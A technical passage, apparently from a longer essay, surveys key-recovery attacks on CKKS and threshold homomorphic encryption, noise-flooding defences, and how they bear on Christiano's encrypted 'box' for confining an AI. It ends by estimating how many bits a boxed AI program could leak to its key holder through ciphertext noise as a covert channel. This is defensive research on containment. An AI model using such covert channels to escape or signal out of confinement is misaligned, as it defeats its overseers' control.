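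They tested four widely used libraries, HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib, with ring degree 2¹⁶ and a modulus of about 350 bits. These parameters give well over 256 bits of security by the usual estimates. The computations were typical of machine learning: the variance of 32,768 numbers, and polynomial approximations of the logistic and exponential functions. They ran each setting 100 times, and for most settings they recovered the key every time. A run took between a few seconds and a minute on an Intel i7-4790, with most of that time spent on generating keys and doing the homomorphic computation rather than on the attack.

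Large numbers caused the attack's failures. With Δ = 2⁵⁰, for example, the attack failed on some runs of the variance computation once the inputs reached a size of 64, because the coefficients no longer fit in double precision. Such settings are still insecure in theory, since a lattice algorithm can correct the small error in polynomial time, but the lattices were too large for existing software. More accurate libraries were easier to attack. A fifth library, RNS-HEAAN, resisted the attack more often only because of a small conversion error in its decoding. When Li and Micciancio converted the numbers more carefully, the attack succeeded much more often.

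Li and Micciancio told the developers about their attack in October 2020, before publishing it. PALISADE's team added noise to the decrypted results in version 1.10.6, and Li and Micciancio confirmed that the attack no longer worked on the updated versions of PALISADE and HElib.

### A security game that includes decryption

CKKS has a valid proof of IND-CPA security. The attack does not contradict it, because the attacker in the IND-CPA game never sees a decrypted result. Li and Micciancio therefore defined a stronger game, IND-CPA-D, where the D stands for decryption. In this game, a referee secretly tosses a coin, and the attacker may then make three kinds of request, as often as they like and in any order.

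- As in IND-CPA, they submit two messages and receive an encryption of one of them. The referee uses the same coin throughout.
- They choose a function and some of the earlier ciphertexts, and receive the evaluated ciphertext.
- They ask for the decryption of any ciphertext produced so far. The referee agrees only if its exact message would be the same for either outcome of the coin.

The attacker again has to guess the coin flip. The condition on decryption rules out trivial wins, such as having either 0 or 1 encrypted and then asking for the decryption. The attacker also can't submit ciphertexts of their own making, so the game models someone who observes but doesn't tamper.

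In an exact scheme, the third kind of request is useless because the attacker knows the messages and the function and can work out the answer. IND-CPA-D is then equivalent to IND-CPA, provided decryption practically never fails. In CKKS, where decryption is approximate, a single decrypted result can reveal the key.

Security can also depend on the number of decryptions. For any q ≥ 2, Li and Micciancio constructed an artificial scheme that is secure for q decryptions but completely insecure for q + 1. The scheme splits the key into q + 1 shares and hides one share in the error of each answer. A claim that an approximate scheme is secure should therefore state how many answers the key holder may release.

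### Noise calibrated by differential privacy

The key holder can defend against this leak by adding random noise to the answer before releasing it. But if the noise is new each time, an attacker can request decryption of the same ciphertext repeatedly and average the answers. Averaging 10,000 decryptions reduces the noise a hundredfold. The key holder can prevent this by deriving the noise from the ciphertext with a secret pseudorandom function, so that repeated requests get the same answer.

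Li, Micciancio and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy*, used differential privacy, a statistical method of protecting individual records with random noise, to work out how much noise is enough. The noise must hide the difference between the exact answer f(m) and the decrypted answer f(m) + e. Suppose |e| is at most t, and the added noise makes any two numbers within t of each other almost indistinguishable. The attacker could then produce a nearly identical answer alone, by computing f(m) and adding the same kind of noise. The attacker therefore learns almost nothing new from the decryption, so the ordinary IND-CPA proof is enough.

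Li and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres t apart, it is t²/(2σ²). Over q decryptions the divergences add up to at most q·t²/(2σ²). For κ bits of security this total has to be at most 2^(−κ−7), which gives

σ = 8·√q·2^(κ/2)·t.

CKKS needs a further factor of √N, to convert between the size of an error in the slots and its size in the coefficients.

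The exponent is κ/2, whereas the flooding described earlier needed noise 2^λ times the old noise to reach a statistical distance of 2^(−λ). Most of the difference comes from how Li and colleagues define bit security. Their definition squares the attacker's advantage, on the grounds that telling apart two distributions at distance δ takes about 1/δ² samples. Their 128 bits correspond to a statistical distance of about 2⁻⁶⁸.

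They also measure computational and statistical security separately. Attacks on the encryption get stronger with more computing time, so the encryption needs a wide margin, such as 128 bits. The added noise protects against an attacker with any amount of computing time, so a smaller number of bits of statistical security, s, may be enough. The noise then depends only on s. The table gives its size for ring degrees up to 2¹⁵, in bits beyond the error bound t.

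| Statistical security s | One decryption | 1,024 decryptions |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.79 bits | 78.79 bits |
| 80 | 49.79 bits | 54.79 bits |
| 64 | 41.79 bits | 46.79 bits |
| 32 | 25.79 bits | 30.79 bits |

The entry for 64 bits and 1,024 decryptions is about 14 decimal digits. If a library computes with 64-bit numbers and the application needs 32 correct bits, CKKS's own error and the added noise must share the remaining 32 bits. The value of s can then be about 32 at best, which Li and colleagues consider too low for most uses. Applications that need only 8 or 16 correct bits can reach an s of 64 or 80, and a library with 128-bit precision removes the problem.

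Adding much less noise would not be safe. Li and colleagues prove this with an attack in which the evaluator adds up 30 products of encrypted numbers. The 60 inputs are either all zero, or B and −B arranged so that the products cancel. The exact answer is zero in both cases, so the referee agrees to decrypt the result, but the error is larger when the inputs are nonzero. Unless the added noise is at least about κ/4 bits, the size of the published number reveals which inputs were used. It is still unknown whether the required amount is closer to κ/4 or κ/2 bits.

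### Can the noise be smaller?

The bound t covers the worst case, and the error in an actual ciphertext is usually far smaller. The PALISADE library therefore tried to estimate the actual error during decryption and add noise in proportion to it. If all the inputs are real numbers, the imaginary parts of the slots contain only noise, so the library could estimate the error from them.

Li and colleagues broke this defence with the function x₁² − x₂, which gives zero for the inputs 0 and 0 and for 32 and 1,024. In 100 runs with one slot in use, the largest published error averaged 2.0·10⁻⁸ for the first pair and 1.1·10⁻⁶ for the second, so the amount of added noise revealed which inputs the computation had used. A boxed program could use the same effect to send the recipient a bit, by switching its working values between two such pairs. The noise level must therefore depend only on public information,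 such as the circuit and the bounds on its inputs.

A second way to use less noise is to calculate a typical error for the circuit instead of a worst-case one. OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, does this, and in 2024 Guo and colleagues published two key-recovery attacks on it. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, by Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, describes the attacks and disputes what they show.

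The first attack relies on the difference between adding many ciphertexts and adding one ciphertext many times. Suppose a library expects a sum of 10,000 independent encryptions of zero. It assumes that their errors partly cancel and leave a noise of 320, as in the earlier example, and adds noise of the same size. The attacker supplies 10,000 copies of one ciphertext with noise e. The errors no longer cancel, and the published answer is 10,000·e plus the added noise, which practically never reaches 5,000. Dividing the answer by 10,000 and rounding gives e exactly, and the attacker recovers the key as before. In the second attack, the attacker has the library estimate the noise for a small sum and then evaluates a much larger one.

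These attacks depend on the added noise being small. With the full amount of noise for s = 64, underestimating the error by a factor of 100 would reduce statistical security from 64 bits to about 51, without immediately breaking the scheme.

Alexandru and colleagues reply that the attacks misuse the library. They argue that adding x₁ to itself 10,000 times is a different circuit from adding 10,000 separate inputs, and that the user should have declared that circuit when generating the keys. They also point out that a worst-case estimate for one circuit would not satisfy the general IND-CPA-D definition either, because a user can run other circuits with larger errors under the same keys. A general guarantee would have to cover all of these circuits, which takes impractically large parameters.

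Their alternative is "application-aware" encryption. The user specifies the permitted circuits and input ranges before generating the keys. The library estimates the noise for those circuits and ranges, and the security claim covers only them. As it runs, the library can compare a circuit with the specification, or refuse to decrypt a result with too much noise, which reveals at most one bit. But the evaluator can't check whether an encrypted input is in the permitted range, so whoever encrypts the data has to check.

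This seems a fair answer for a company that runs one known model on its own customers' data. But much of the security then depends on the user's discipline, and Alexandru and colleagues acknowledge that no library can prevent every misuse. In a box, the specification would have to include every program the interpreter might run, so a box that releases CKKS answers needs the worst-case bound, as it does for flooding.

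*Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures* (Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues, May 2025) examines how much security remains with less noise if nobody misuses the system. It assumes that everyone computes honestly on fresh, independent ciphertexts, and that an attacker later obtains everything one honest party saw, including the random numbers that party used to encrypt.

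The noise in a fresh ciphertext is u·e − s·e₀ + e₁, where s is the secret key, e is the error in the public key, and u, e₀ and e₁ are the sender's random numbers. An attacker who knows the last three and the message can turn each published answer into a linear equation in s and e, in which the added noise is the only error. Each further answer narrows down s and e a little more. The attacker can then try to

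- feed these hints into a lattice attack on the public key,
- round the best estimates of s and e to whole numbers, once they are precise enough, or
- guess some of the coefficients this way and find the rest with a lattice attack.

Bergamaschi and colleagues considered adding noise with the same variance as the existing noise, 100 times that variance, or t times that variance, where t is the number of published answers. The smallest amount reduces precision by only about one bit. Calculating the remaining security directly would require matrices with up to about 256,000 rows and columns. Even for a ring degree of 256 and 16 answers, the calculation took about a week on a supercomputer, so they derived formulas to use instead. They don't recommend a particular noise level, but they suggest that losing 10 or 15 bits of security may be acceptable if the parameters started at 256, and that the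 key holder can limit the loss by changing keys regularly.

Such estimates cover only the best attacks known today. *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) instead bases security on the assumed hardness of HintLWE, a version of LWE in which the attacker also receives noisy linear hints about the secret, much like the equations above. KR-D, the weaker of the two security goals, requires only that an attacker who sees decrypted answers cannot recover the key.

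If the answers are discrete, as text is, computing in CKKS and rounding at decryption avoids the trade-off. IND-CPA security is then enough, as long as the noise is too small to change the rounded value. Rounding is less reliable for arbitrary real numbers, because an answer at the boundary between two rounded values rounds up or down depending on the noise.

### Hiding the circuit from the key holder

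For circuit privacy, the evaluator has to add noise to the ciphertext, as in ordinary flooding, because noise that the key holder adds after decryption can't hide anything from the key holder.

Kluczniak and Santato argue that Gentry's definition of circuit privacy, which compares the result with a fresh encryption of the exact answer, does not fit approximate schemes. In the earlier example of 300 × 400, the CKKS result decrypts to 121,002, while a simulator that knows only the exact answer would encrypt 120,000. A simulator that also adds large noise could avoid this mismatch, and their own proof in effect uses one, so the problem is more with the definition's wording than with the idea of simulation.

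They replace the definition with a game called IND-CFA, for indistinguishability against a chosen function attack.

1. The attacker receives all the random numbers for generating the keys and encrypting the inputs, and therefore knows the secret key and every initial error.
2. The attacker picks the inputs and two circuits from a permitted class. Both circuits must have the same exact answer on these inputs.
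3. The evaluator runs one of the two, chosen at random, and returns the resulting ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which circuit it was.

To make CKKS secure in this game, the evaluator adds a fresh encryption of zero and then Gaussian noise with standard deviation

σ = 8·√N·2^(λ/2)·T,

where T bounds the error of every circuit in the permitted class. If the evaluator used the bound for the actual circuit, the amount of noise would reveal something about the circuit, just as PALISADE's measured noise revealed the inputs. The result can still give away what all the circuits in the class have in common, such as their maximum depth.

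In the game, both circuits run on the same inputs, whereas two boxed programs are different inputs to the same interpreter. The proof uses only the bound on the error, so it should also apply to the box if T covers every program. The proof also treats the *a* part of the ciphertext as perfectly uniform after the evaluator adds the encryption of zero. With the short public key of CKKS, that part is only computationally indistinguishable from uniform, assuming ring-LWE is hard, so the guarantee is presumably computational.

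Kluczniak and Santato show that the evaluator can't use much less noise. Their attacker encrypts x = B and submits the circuits x^d and x^d + B·x^(d−1) − B^d, which both output B^d. If the initial error is e, the first circuit's error is about d·B^(d−1)·e, and the B·x^(d−1) term in the second adds about (d − 1)·B^(d−1)·e.

With d = 2, B = 100 and e = 3, and leaving out e_mult, the first circuit gives 103² = 10,609. The second gives 10,609 + 10,300 − 10,000 = 10,909. The exact answer is 10,000, so the errors are 609 and 909. The attacker knows the key and can compute both outputs in advance, so they only have to check which is closer to the returned value. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 10 would make no difference, and even a standard deviation of 300 would leave the attacker right about 69 percent of the time.

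This attack implies that λ bits of security require about λ/2 bits of added noise, minus a term that depends on B and the size of the fresh noise. The defence uses λ/2 bits plus similar terms, so the two bounds match in the part that grows with λ. The corresponding bounds for IND-CPA-D still differ by a factor of two.

Kluczniak and Santato calculated the size of the noise for private machine-learning inference, with λ = 128, messages up to 2¹⁰ and ring degrees up to 2¹⁵. Depth is the highest degree of the polynomial that the evaluator computes, and width is the number of variables in that polynomial.

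| Depth | Width 1 | Width 8 | Width 32 | Width 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.50 bits | 87.67 bits | 89.54 bits | 92.50 bits |
| 2 | 97.08 bits | 100.99 bits | 104.63 bits | 110.51 bits |
| 3 | 108.08 bits | 113.45 bits | 118.76 bits | 127.53 bits |

Unlike the figures for IND-CPA-D, these include the bound T on the old error, but they are probably too low. The formula gives exactly these values if the bound on the fresh noise is 1, but public-key encryption at this ring degree typically produces fresh noise of about 600, which would add at least nine bits. The definition of bit security again squares the advantage, so reaching a statistical distance of 2⁻⁸⁰ would require λ = 152, which adds another 12 bits. A 350-bit modulus, as in Li and Micciancio's tests, has room for this much noise, but fewer bits are left for the computation.

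The evaluator's noise also doesn't protect the key from recipients. It changes b and the decrypted answer v by the same amount, so a recipient who sees the final ciphertext can still compute ⟨a,s⟩ exactly as b − v. To get both kinds of protection, a service needs the evaluator to add noise before decryption and the key holder to add noise afterwards.

Combining the two creates another problem, according to the 2026 poster *Provably Secure Approximate Computation Protocols from CKKS*. The client adds e₁ to the decrypted answer and the server adds e₂ to the ciphertext, so the official output contains both. But the client knows e₁ and can subtract it, which leaves an answer closer to the exact one than the protocol is supposed to reveal. A simulator given only the official output cannot reproduce what the client sees, so the usual kind of security proof fails. This is more a gap in the proof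 than an attack on the server's function, since a large enough e₂ can still hide the function by itself. The poster proposes that the client and server generate the noise together.

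## What leaks when several key holders decrypt together?

In Christiano's box, a single key holder could decrypt a rejected answer, or the AI's whole working memory, out of curiosity or under pressure. The builder of a box can prevent this with threshold decryption, which splits the key among several people so that none of them can decrypt anything alone. *Multiparty Computation with Low Communication, Computation and Interaction via Threshold FHE* (Asharov, Jain and colleagues, 2012) describes a homomorphic scheme of this kind, in which the parties jointly generate one public key and share the matching secret key.

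Splitting the key creates a new leak, because to decrypt together the parties have to exchange information that depends on their parts of the key. In the simplest protocol, this exchange exposes the phase, including the noise, even in an exact scheme.

### Adding up the shares

The simplest way to split a key s is to write it as a sum of N random vectors, s = s₁ + … + s_N modulo q, and give one to each party. Any N − 1 of these vectors are uniformly random, so together they reveal nothing about s. The parties then decrypt a ciphertext (a, b) in three steps.

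1. Each party computes pᵢ = ⟨a,sᵢ⟩ and publishes it. This is its partial decryption, or decryption share.
2. Someone adds up the shares. The sum is ⟨a,s⟩, because the parts of the key add up to s.
3. Subtracting this sum from b gives the phase, and rounding the phase gives the message.

The toy key (5, 12) modulo 64 is the sum of s₁ = (40, 7) and s₂ = (29, 5). For the ciphertext ((9, 20), 15), the first party publishes 52 and the second publishes 41. The shares add up to 93, which is 29 modulo 64, so the phase is 15 − 29 = 50, as before. Anyone who sees the two shares knows that the message is 3 and the noise is 2.

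They can also find the key. For the second toy ciphertext, ((30, 11), 55), the first party publishes 61. Its two shares give the equations

- 9x + 20y = 52 (mod 64), and
- 30x + 11y = 61 (mod 64),

whose only solution is (40, 7), the first party's part of the key. The second party can add its own (29, 5) and then decrypt everything alone. With real parameters this takes about n decryptions, or sometimes a single one in a ring scheme. It is essentially Li and Micciancio's attack on CKKS, but an exact scheme no longer prevents it by rounding, because the parties exchange their shares before anyone rounds.

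### Smudging the shares

Asharov and colleagues, and later Dan Boneh and colleagues in *Threshold Cryptosystems from Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018), solved this by having the key holders do the flooding instead of the evaluator. Each party adds random noise dᵢ to its share and publishes ⟨a,sᵢ⟩ + dᵢ, where dᵢ is about 2^λ times larger than the bound on the ciphertext's noise.

Up to N − 1 of the parties might collude and subtract the noise they added. One honest party's noise therefore has to be enough on its own, so every party has to add the full amount. In the earlier example, with old noise below 2²⁰ and λ = 80, each party adds noise of up to 2¹⁰⁰. For 16 parties the total can reach 2¹⁰⁴, and a one-bit message needs a modulus slightly above 2¹⁰⁶, compared with 2¹⁰² for a single key holder.

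To see why this is secure, suppose all the parties except the last collude. They know the ciphertext, their own parts of the key and the answer m. From these they can compute a substitute for the last party's share,

b − (q/t)·m − ⟨a,s₁⟩ − … − ⟨a,s_(N−1)⟩ + d,

where d is fresh noise of the same size as the last party's. The real share has the same form, except that it also contains −e. If the second toy party tries this for the first ciphertext and leaves out d, it gets 15 − 48 − 41 = −74, which is 54 modulo 64. The real share was 52, and the difference is the noise, 2. Once d is large enough to hide this difference, the smudging lemma makes the real share and the substitute almost indistinguishable. The colluding parties therefore learn almost nothing from the real share that they couldn't have worked out from the answer.

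Partial decryptions with this property are called simulatable. The statistical distances add up over repeated decryptions, so a distance of 2⁻⁸⁰ for one decryption becomes about 2⁻⁶⁰ for a million.

Smudging the shares does not sanitize the ciphertext, so if all N key holders collude, they can leave out the smudging noise and read the original noise from the phase. A box that must withstand such collusion also needs sanitization before decryption. Even then, the same people could decrypt the AI's memory if they obtained the evaluator's files.

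### When some parties are missing

If every key holder must take part, one lost key makes all the ciphertexts unreadable. Designers therefore often let any t of the N parties decrypt, using Shamir's secret sharing. The secret is the value of a random polynomial at 0, and each party gets the polynomial's value at another point. For t = 2 the polynomial is a line, s + rx. Parties 1 and 3 hold s + r and s + 3r, and they can recover s as

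(3·(s + r) − (s + 3r))/2.

This division can greatly enlarge the smudging noise. Modulo 61, dividing by 2 means multiplying by 31, because 2·31 = 62, which is 1 modulo 61. If party 3 adds a noise of 1 to its share, the result is off by 30, the largest possible error on a circle of 61 numbers. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* (2025) gives this as the reason ordinary smudging can make decryption fail when only some of the parties take part. In *Tulva* (2026), Cini, Guimarães and colleagues keep the multipliers small by carefully choosing where they evaluate the polynomial.

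Tulva also protects unfinished decryptions, which matter for a box because the key holders may disagree. Suppose decryption needs 16 shares, ten key holders publish theirs, and the others refuse. The answer should stay hidden even if five of those who refused secretly work with an attacker. Most security definitions don't cover this case because they assume the attacker already has t − 1 parts of the key (here 15), so any further share would complete the decryption. Tulva's security proof covers it, assuming LWE is hard.

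Tulva first converts the ciphertext, using only public information, so that a separate key can decrypt it, and only this key is split among the holders. With 512 key holders, any 16 of whom can decrypt, the conversion takes 0.5 seconds, each partial decryption 3.7 milliseconds and combining the shares 0.5 milliseconds. The scheme still uses flooding. It also relies on a trusted dealer to generate and distribute the keys, which is a serious drawback for a box because the dealer could decrypt everything. Cini and colleagues leave a version without the dealer to future work.

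### Less noise and a broken proof

Large smudging noise makes the shares long and requires a large modulus. In 2023, Katharina Boudgoust and Peter Scholl tried to avoid this with an analysis based on Rényi divergence, in which the noise grows with the number of decryptions instead of with 2^λ. They started from a circuit-private scheme and showed that an attacker who sees partial decryptions can't recover a whole random message. Recovering the message is a search problem, for which Rényi divergence works well. They then used a general conversion to get the usual guarantee that an attacker can't tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains.

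*Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Passelègue and Stehlé, 2024) showed that the conversion can fail. It constructed a circuit-private scheme that becomes insecure when combined with the conversion. In simplified form, the attack works as follows.

1. The attacker receives a ciphertext (a, b) of one of two messages and wants to know which.
2. They ask for an encryption of the leading digits of a, which they are allowed to choose as a message.
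3. They have the evaluator apply the identity function to it. The scheme is built so that this leaves a noise roughly equal to the message multiplied by the key, which here is close to ⟨a,s⟩.
4. They ask for the partial decryptions. The small smudging noise doesn't hide this value, so they subtract it from b and read the message.

The noise in this scheme depends on the message and the key but not on the circuit, so the scheme is still circuit private. The scheme is artificial, and the attack breaks no system in use. But Boudgoust and Scholl now claim security only against attackers who fix all their requests before seeing any ciphertext. A box that encrypts one program and runs it once seems close to this setting, but a service that keeps accepting new inputs is not.

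Passelègue and Stehlé also found that small smudging noise is not enough for threshold BFV. Li and colleagues' attack on CKKS, which used products that cancel, also works here because BFV products contain terms in which messages multiply errors. Combining the shares reveals the resulting noise. The parties can use less smudging noise if someone sanitizes the ciphertext first, but sanitization only works if its random numbers stay secret from the attacker, and any of the key holders might be the attacker.

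### A server that randomizes first

Passelègue and Stehlé therefore give this task to a server outside the group. The computation uses a modulus Q = p·q′, where p is about 2^λ and q′ is small.

1. The server adds large Gaussian noise to the b part, divides both parts by p, and rounds the results randomly to nearby whole numbers.
2. Each party computes its share from this smaller ciphertext and adds a small amount of Gaussian noise.

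The first step combines flooding with modulus switching. It leaves noise that is almost exactly Gaussian, with a spread that depends only on the scheme's parameters and the length of the key vector. A simulator given this length can generate noise with the same distribution, so it can imitate the shares. The proof assumes that LWE is hard, so the guarantee is computational.

The noise the parties add does not have to grow with the number of decryptions. The ciphertexts and shares they exchange are also small, since only the server works with the large modulus. All N parties have to take part, and up to N − 1 of them may collude with each other, but none may collude with the server. Someone who knew the server's random numbers could undo the flooding, and the small noise in the shares might then not protect the messages. In a box, the evaluator could take on the server's role, but the key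 holders would then also depend on its honesty.

Passelègue and Stehlé describe a second protocol that can avoid large noise. The evaluator encrypts the answer again inside the homomorphic computation, under an ordinary threshold scheme. A separate party, the transcryptor, holds the homomorphic key. It removes the outer encryption and sends the inner ciphertext to the key holders, who decrypt it together. If the outer scheme is circuit private, for example because the evaluator uses one of the small-noise sanitizers, the transcryptor learns nothing about the computation from the noise. The protocol assumes that the transcryptor and the server don't collude. It is a poor fit for a box because the transcryptor could decrypt the AI's memory alone.

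*Error-Simulatable Sanitization for TFHE and Applications* (Smart and Walter, 2025) extended the server-aided approach to TFHE, whose modulus is too small for flooding. The server instead sanitizes the ciphertext with a randomized bootstrapping. According to *Ajax* (Hu, Liang and colleagues), this allows small parameters, but the bootstrapping takes a lot of computation, and the server must again be honest and not collude with the parties that decrypt.

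### Removing the noise before opening the answer

Hu and colleagues remove the noise while it is still split among the parties, so nobody sees it. They use the fact that the phase modulo the gap Δ = q/t is just the noise.

In the toy example, the first party subtracts its 52 from 15 and gets −37, which is 27 modulo 64. The second party holds −41, which is 23 modulo 64. These are shares of the phase, 50. The gap is 16, and modulo 16 the shares become 11 and 7. They add up to 18, which is 2 modulo 16, so the parties already hold shares of the noise, 2.

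1. In advance, they jointly create a random number r between −8 and 7 that none of them knows, and each holds shares of it modulo 16 and modulo 64. Suppose r = 5.
2. They add their shares of r to their shares of the noise and publish the results, which reveal the sum, 2 + 5 = 7. Since r is uniformly random, this sum gives no information about the noise.
3. Subtracting r from 7, still in shares, gives them shares of the noise modulo 64. They subtract these from their shares of the phase and publish what remains. The result is 48, the exact position of the message 3.

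The method fails if the noise plus r falls outside the range from −8 to 7, which happens with probability |e|/Δ, or 1 in 8 here. Hu and colleagues' parameters give about 30 bits of statistical security. For the earlier answer of 8,000 one-bit ciphertexts, the failure probabilities would add up to about 2⁻¹⁷, or 1 in 130,000. This may be acceptable for a commercial service, but it is far weaker than the 80 bits discussed earlier.

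By their own calculation, flooding at 30 bits in the same scheme would need the same 128 bits of online communication per party, but only one round of messages instead of two. Their method's advantage is that it works with a wider range of parameters, including smaller moduli, which makes the computation before decryption faster. On a local network, a decryption takes 0.9 milliseconds with two parties and 4.4 milliseconds with eleven, averaged over 20,000 ciphertexts. The method remains secure if all but one of the decrypting parties collude, as long as they follow the protocol. The number of decryptions has no fixed limit, but each one uses up a new r.

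*High-Throughput Universally Composable Threshold FHE Decryption* (Zyskind, Zarchy and colleagues) also avoids flooding. The parties jointly round the phase without revealing it, so all of them must be online at the same time. *Threshold (T)FHE without smudging by means of correct threshold additive HE* (Bondarchuk, Sirdey and colleagues, 2026) instead sanitizes the ciphertext and encrypts its b part with Paillier, an older scheme that can add encrypted numbers without noise.

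### CKKS with several keys

In CKKS, smudging also makes the answer less precise. Kluczniak and Santato worked out how much noise is necessary in a multi-key version, in which each party generates its own key pair and the evaluator combines ciphertexts under different keys. The evaluator adds smudging noise to the result, and each party adds its own to its decryption share.

The construction mentioned earlier, in which a server encrypts its circuit and runs a public interpreter on it, uses this version with two keys, the server's and the customer's. The server returns the result with its own partial decryption, and the customer adds the missing share. The circuit stays encrypted throughout, but the customer learns the phase and therefore the noise. Kluczniak and Santato prove that this construction gives circuit privacy if the partial decryptions are secure. However, they are secure only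 because of the flooding, which has to be about as large as with a single key, so encrypting the boxed AI's code doesn't remove the need for flooding either.

Their attack on smaller noise needs only two parties. The attacker encrypts 100 with a known error of 3, and the honest party encrypts a secret message m, either 0 or 100, with an error of 2. The evaluator computes x₁x₂ − 100x₁, where x₁ is the honest party's input and x₂ is the attacker's. The exact answer is 0 in both cases, but the error, excluding what the scheme itself contributes, is (m + 2)·3, which is 6 if m is 0 and 306 if m is 100. The added noise must therefore hide a difference of 300. In general, λ bits of security require about λ/2 bits of noise, minus terms that depend on the ring degree and the fresh noise.

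The table gives the noise that Kluczniak and Santato calculated for 128-bit security and ring degrees up to 2¹⁵. A query is one evaluated result for which the attacker sees the partial decryptions.

| Parties | 1 query | 32 queries | 1,024 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.13 bits | 83.64 bits | 86.14 bits |
| 4 | 82.13 bits | 84.64 bits | 87.14 bits |
| 8 | 83.13 bits | 85.64 bits | 88.14 bits |
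| 32 | 85.13 bits | 87.64 bits | 90.14 bits |

Doubling the number of parties requires one more bit, and so does quadrupling the number of queries. The formula behind the table includes only the noise of fresh encryptions, so a long computation with many multiplications would need considerably more bits.

### Averages in federated learning

In federated learning, several organizations, such as hospitals, train a common AI model without pooling their data. Each organization, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends the update to a server, which averages the updates. A single update can reveal information about the training data, so the clients can encrypt their updates under a shared key and decrypt only the average.

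*A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pedrouzo-Ulloa and Pérez-González, 2024) reports timings for private averaging with smudging noise 2⁶⁴ times larger than the ciphertext's own noise. With 16 clients, 1.6 million model parameters and 45 bits of precision, the modulus had 240 bits and one round took 3.9 seconds on a single processor thread, including 2.5 seconds for decryption. With 32 clients and 60 bits of precision, CKKS took 8 seconds and BFV took 8.7, so CKKS was competitive even with this much noise.

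The noise still makes the ciphertexts larger. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa estimated in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (September 2026) that it can easily double the data the clients send. In their protocol, each client encrypts under its own secret key, and the clients keep track of the ciphertext noise and cancel it during decryption. The smudging noise can then be as small as the ordinary encryption error. The protocol remains secure if the server colludes with all but one of the clients, but only if everyone follows the rules. It also works only for averages, which is a natural limit for this approach because addition just sums the errors, while multiplication mixes each client's errors with the other clients' messages.

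Some implementations add much less noise than the proofs require. *HE-OFT* (2026), a system for jointly fine-tuning AI models, uses smudging noise only eight times as large as the noise of a fresh encryption, a value that its software library uses for tests. With ten parties decrypting, an attacker could recover the key by averaging this noise away over about 500,000 repeated decryptions of the same result, which is roughly the number of queries the system allows for. The number of repetitions needed grows with the square of the noise, so increasing the noise to 2²⁵ would make the attack impractical while still leaving 20 bits of the scaling factor for the answer.

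### Threshold decryption in use

Cini and colleagues name Zama and Fhenix as companies with production systems for confidential smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that compute on encrypted balances. A group of key holders decrypts only particular results, such as whether a payment succeeded.

According to Zama's *Noise squashing* documentation, the nodes that hold the key shares in its protocol protect these decryptions by adding a large amount of random noise before they decrypt. An operation called noise squashing first makes room for this noise. The documentation's example uses ciphertexts with two message bits and two carry bits, with parameters chosen for a failure probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸.

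Zama's researchers had proposed a protocol of this kind in *Noah's Ark* (Dahl, Demmler and colleagues, 2023). It bootstraps only the final result to a larger modulus, so that the parties can flood their shares with noise. Hu and colleagues put its statistical security at roughly 40 bits. The protocol also tolerates parties that send false shares, as long as they are fewer than a third of the group.

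## How many bits could a boxed program put into the noise?

Most of the sanitizers above are designed to make any two histories almost indistinguishable, so that the key holder can't learn even one bit. For a boxed AI, the total amount of information the noise could carry also matters, because a program with a tiny chance of sending one bit is less dangerous than a program that can send out its own source code.

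Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to stop it from passing the data to the program's owner. The program might use a legitimate channel, such as the bill for the service, which the owner has to see and which could hide a few bits or tens of bits. It might also use a covert channel, which was never meant to carry information, such as varying its load on the computer while another program measures the system's performance. In Christiano's box, the answer is a legitimate channel and the noise is a covert one.

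Random disturbances don't close a covert channel. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets information through reliably as long as the program has any effect at all, although the rate may be very low. The operating system can block the channel by forcing the program's visible behaviour into a pattern the customer has chosen, for instance by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. If the overhead is too high, the customer can accept some leakage and limit the channel's capacity. Full sanitization resembles blocking the channel, and a smaller amount of flooding resembles limiting its capacity.

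The capacity of a channel is the most information that one use of it can carry on average, whatever code the sender chooses. An upper bound on the capacity therefore holds however clever the program is. The bounds below are original calculations from standard results in information theory, not figures from a published paper. They assume that the key holder sees the final ciphertexts but not the program's working memory, which the key holder could otherwise decrypt.

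### The ceiling for raw noise

A large ring ciphertext has 32,768 coefficients. If the noise in each has 20 bits, the ciphertext's noise can hold at most 32,768 × 20 = 655,360 bits, or 80 kilobytes, which is enough for about 13,000 words of plain text. In a TFHE-style scheme, each ciphertext has only one noise value, but an answer needs many ciphertexts. The earlier answer of 1,000 characters, with one ciphertext per bit, has 8,000 noise values. At 20 bits each, they could hold up to 20 kilobytes.

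A boxed program can't reach this ceiling, because it would have to set every noise value exactly and it has no access to the errors that its working values multiply.

To estimate how much this ignorance matters, suppose the program could set the standard deviation of each coefficient's noise separately, anywhere from 1 to 2²⁰, and that neither the program nor the key holder has access to the underlying Gaussian errors. The key holder then sees the chosen standard deviation multiplied by a random number. On a logarithmic scale, the random number is added instead, so it blurs every standard deviation by the same amount. For example, a noise value of 1,000 could easily come from a standard deviation of 700 or 3,000.

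The information that gets through is the entropy (uncertainty, measured in bits) of the blurred value minus the entropy of the blur. The blurred value has at most 5.4 bits of entropy and the blur has 2.5, so each coefficient carries less than 3 bits instead of 20. This reduces the total from 80 kilobytes to less than 12.

Even this assumes more control than the program is likely to have. Ring multiplication mixes all the coefficients, other operations add their own noise, and the program can't predict how its choices will affect the noise after bootstrapping.

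But this is only an estimate for a simple model. A key holder who knew the original errors could work out the multipliers, as in the earlier weighted-sum example. The evaluator has to add noise to get a bound that doesn't depend on what the program can do or what the key holder knows.

### A bound from Kullback–Leibler divergence

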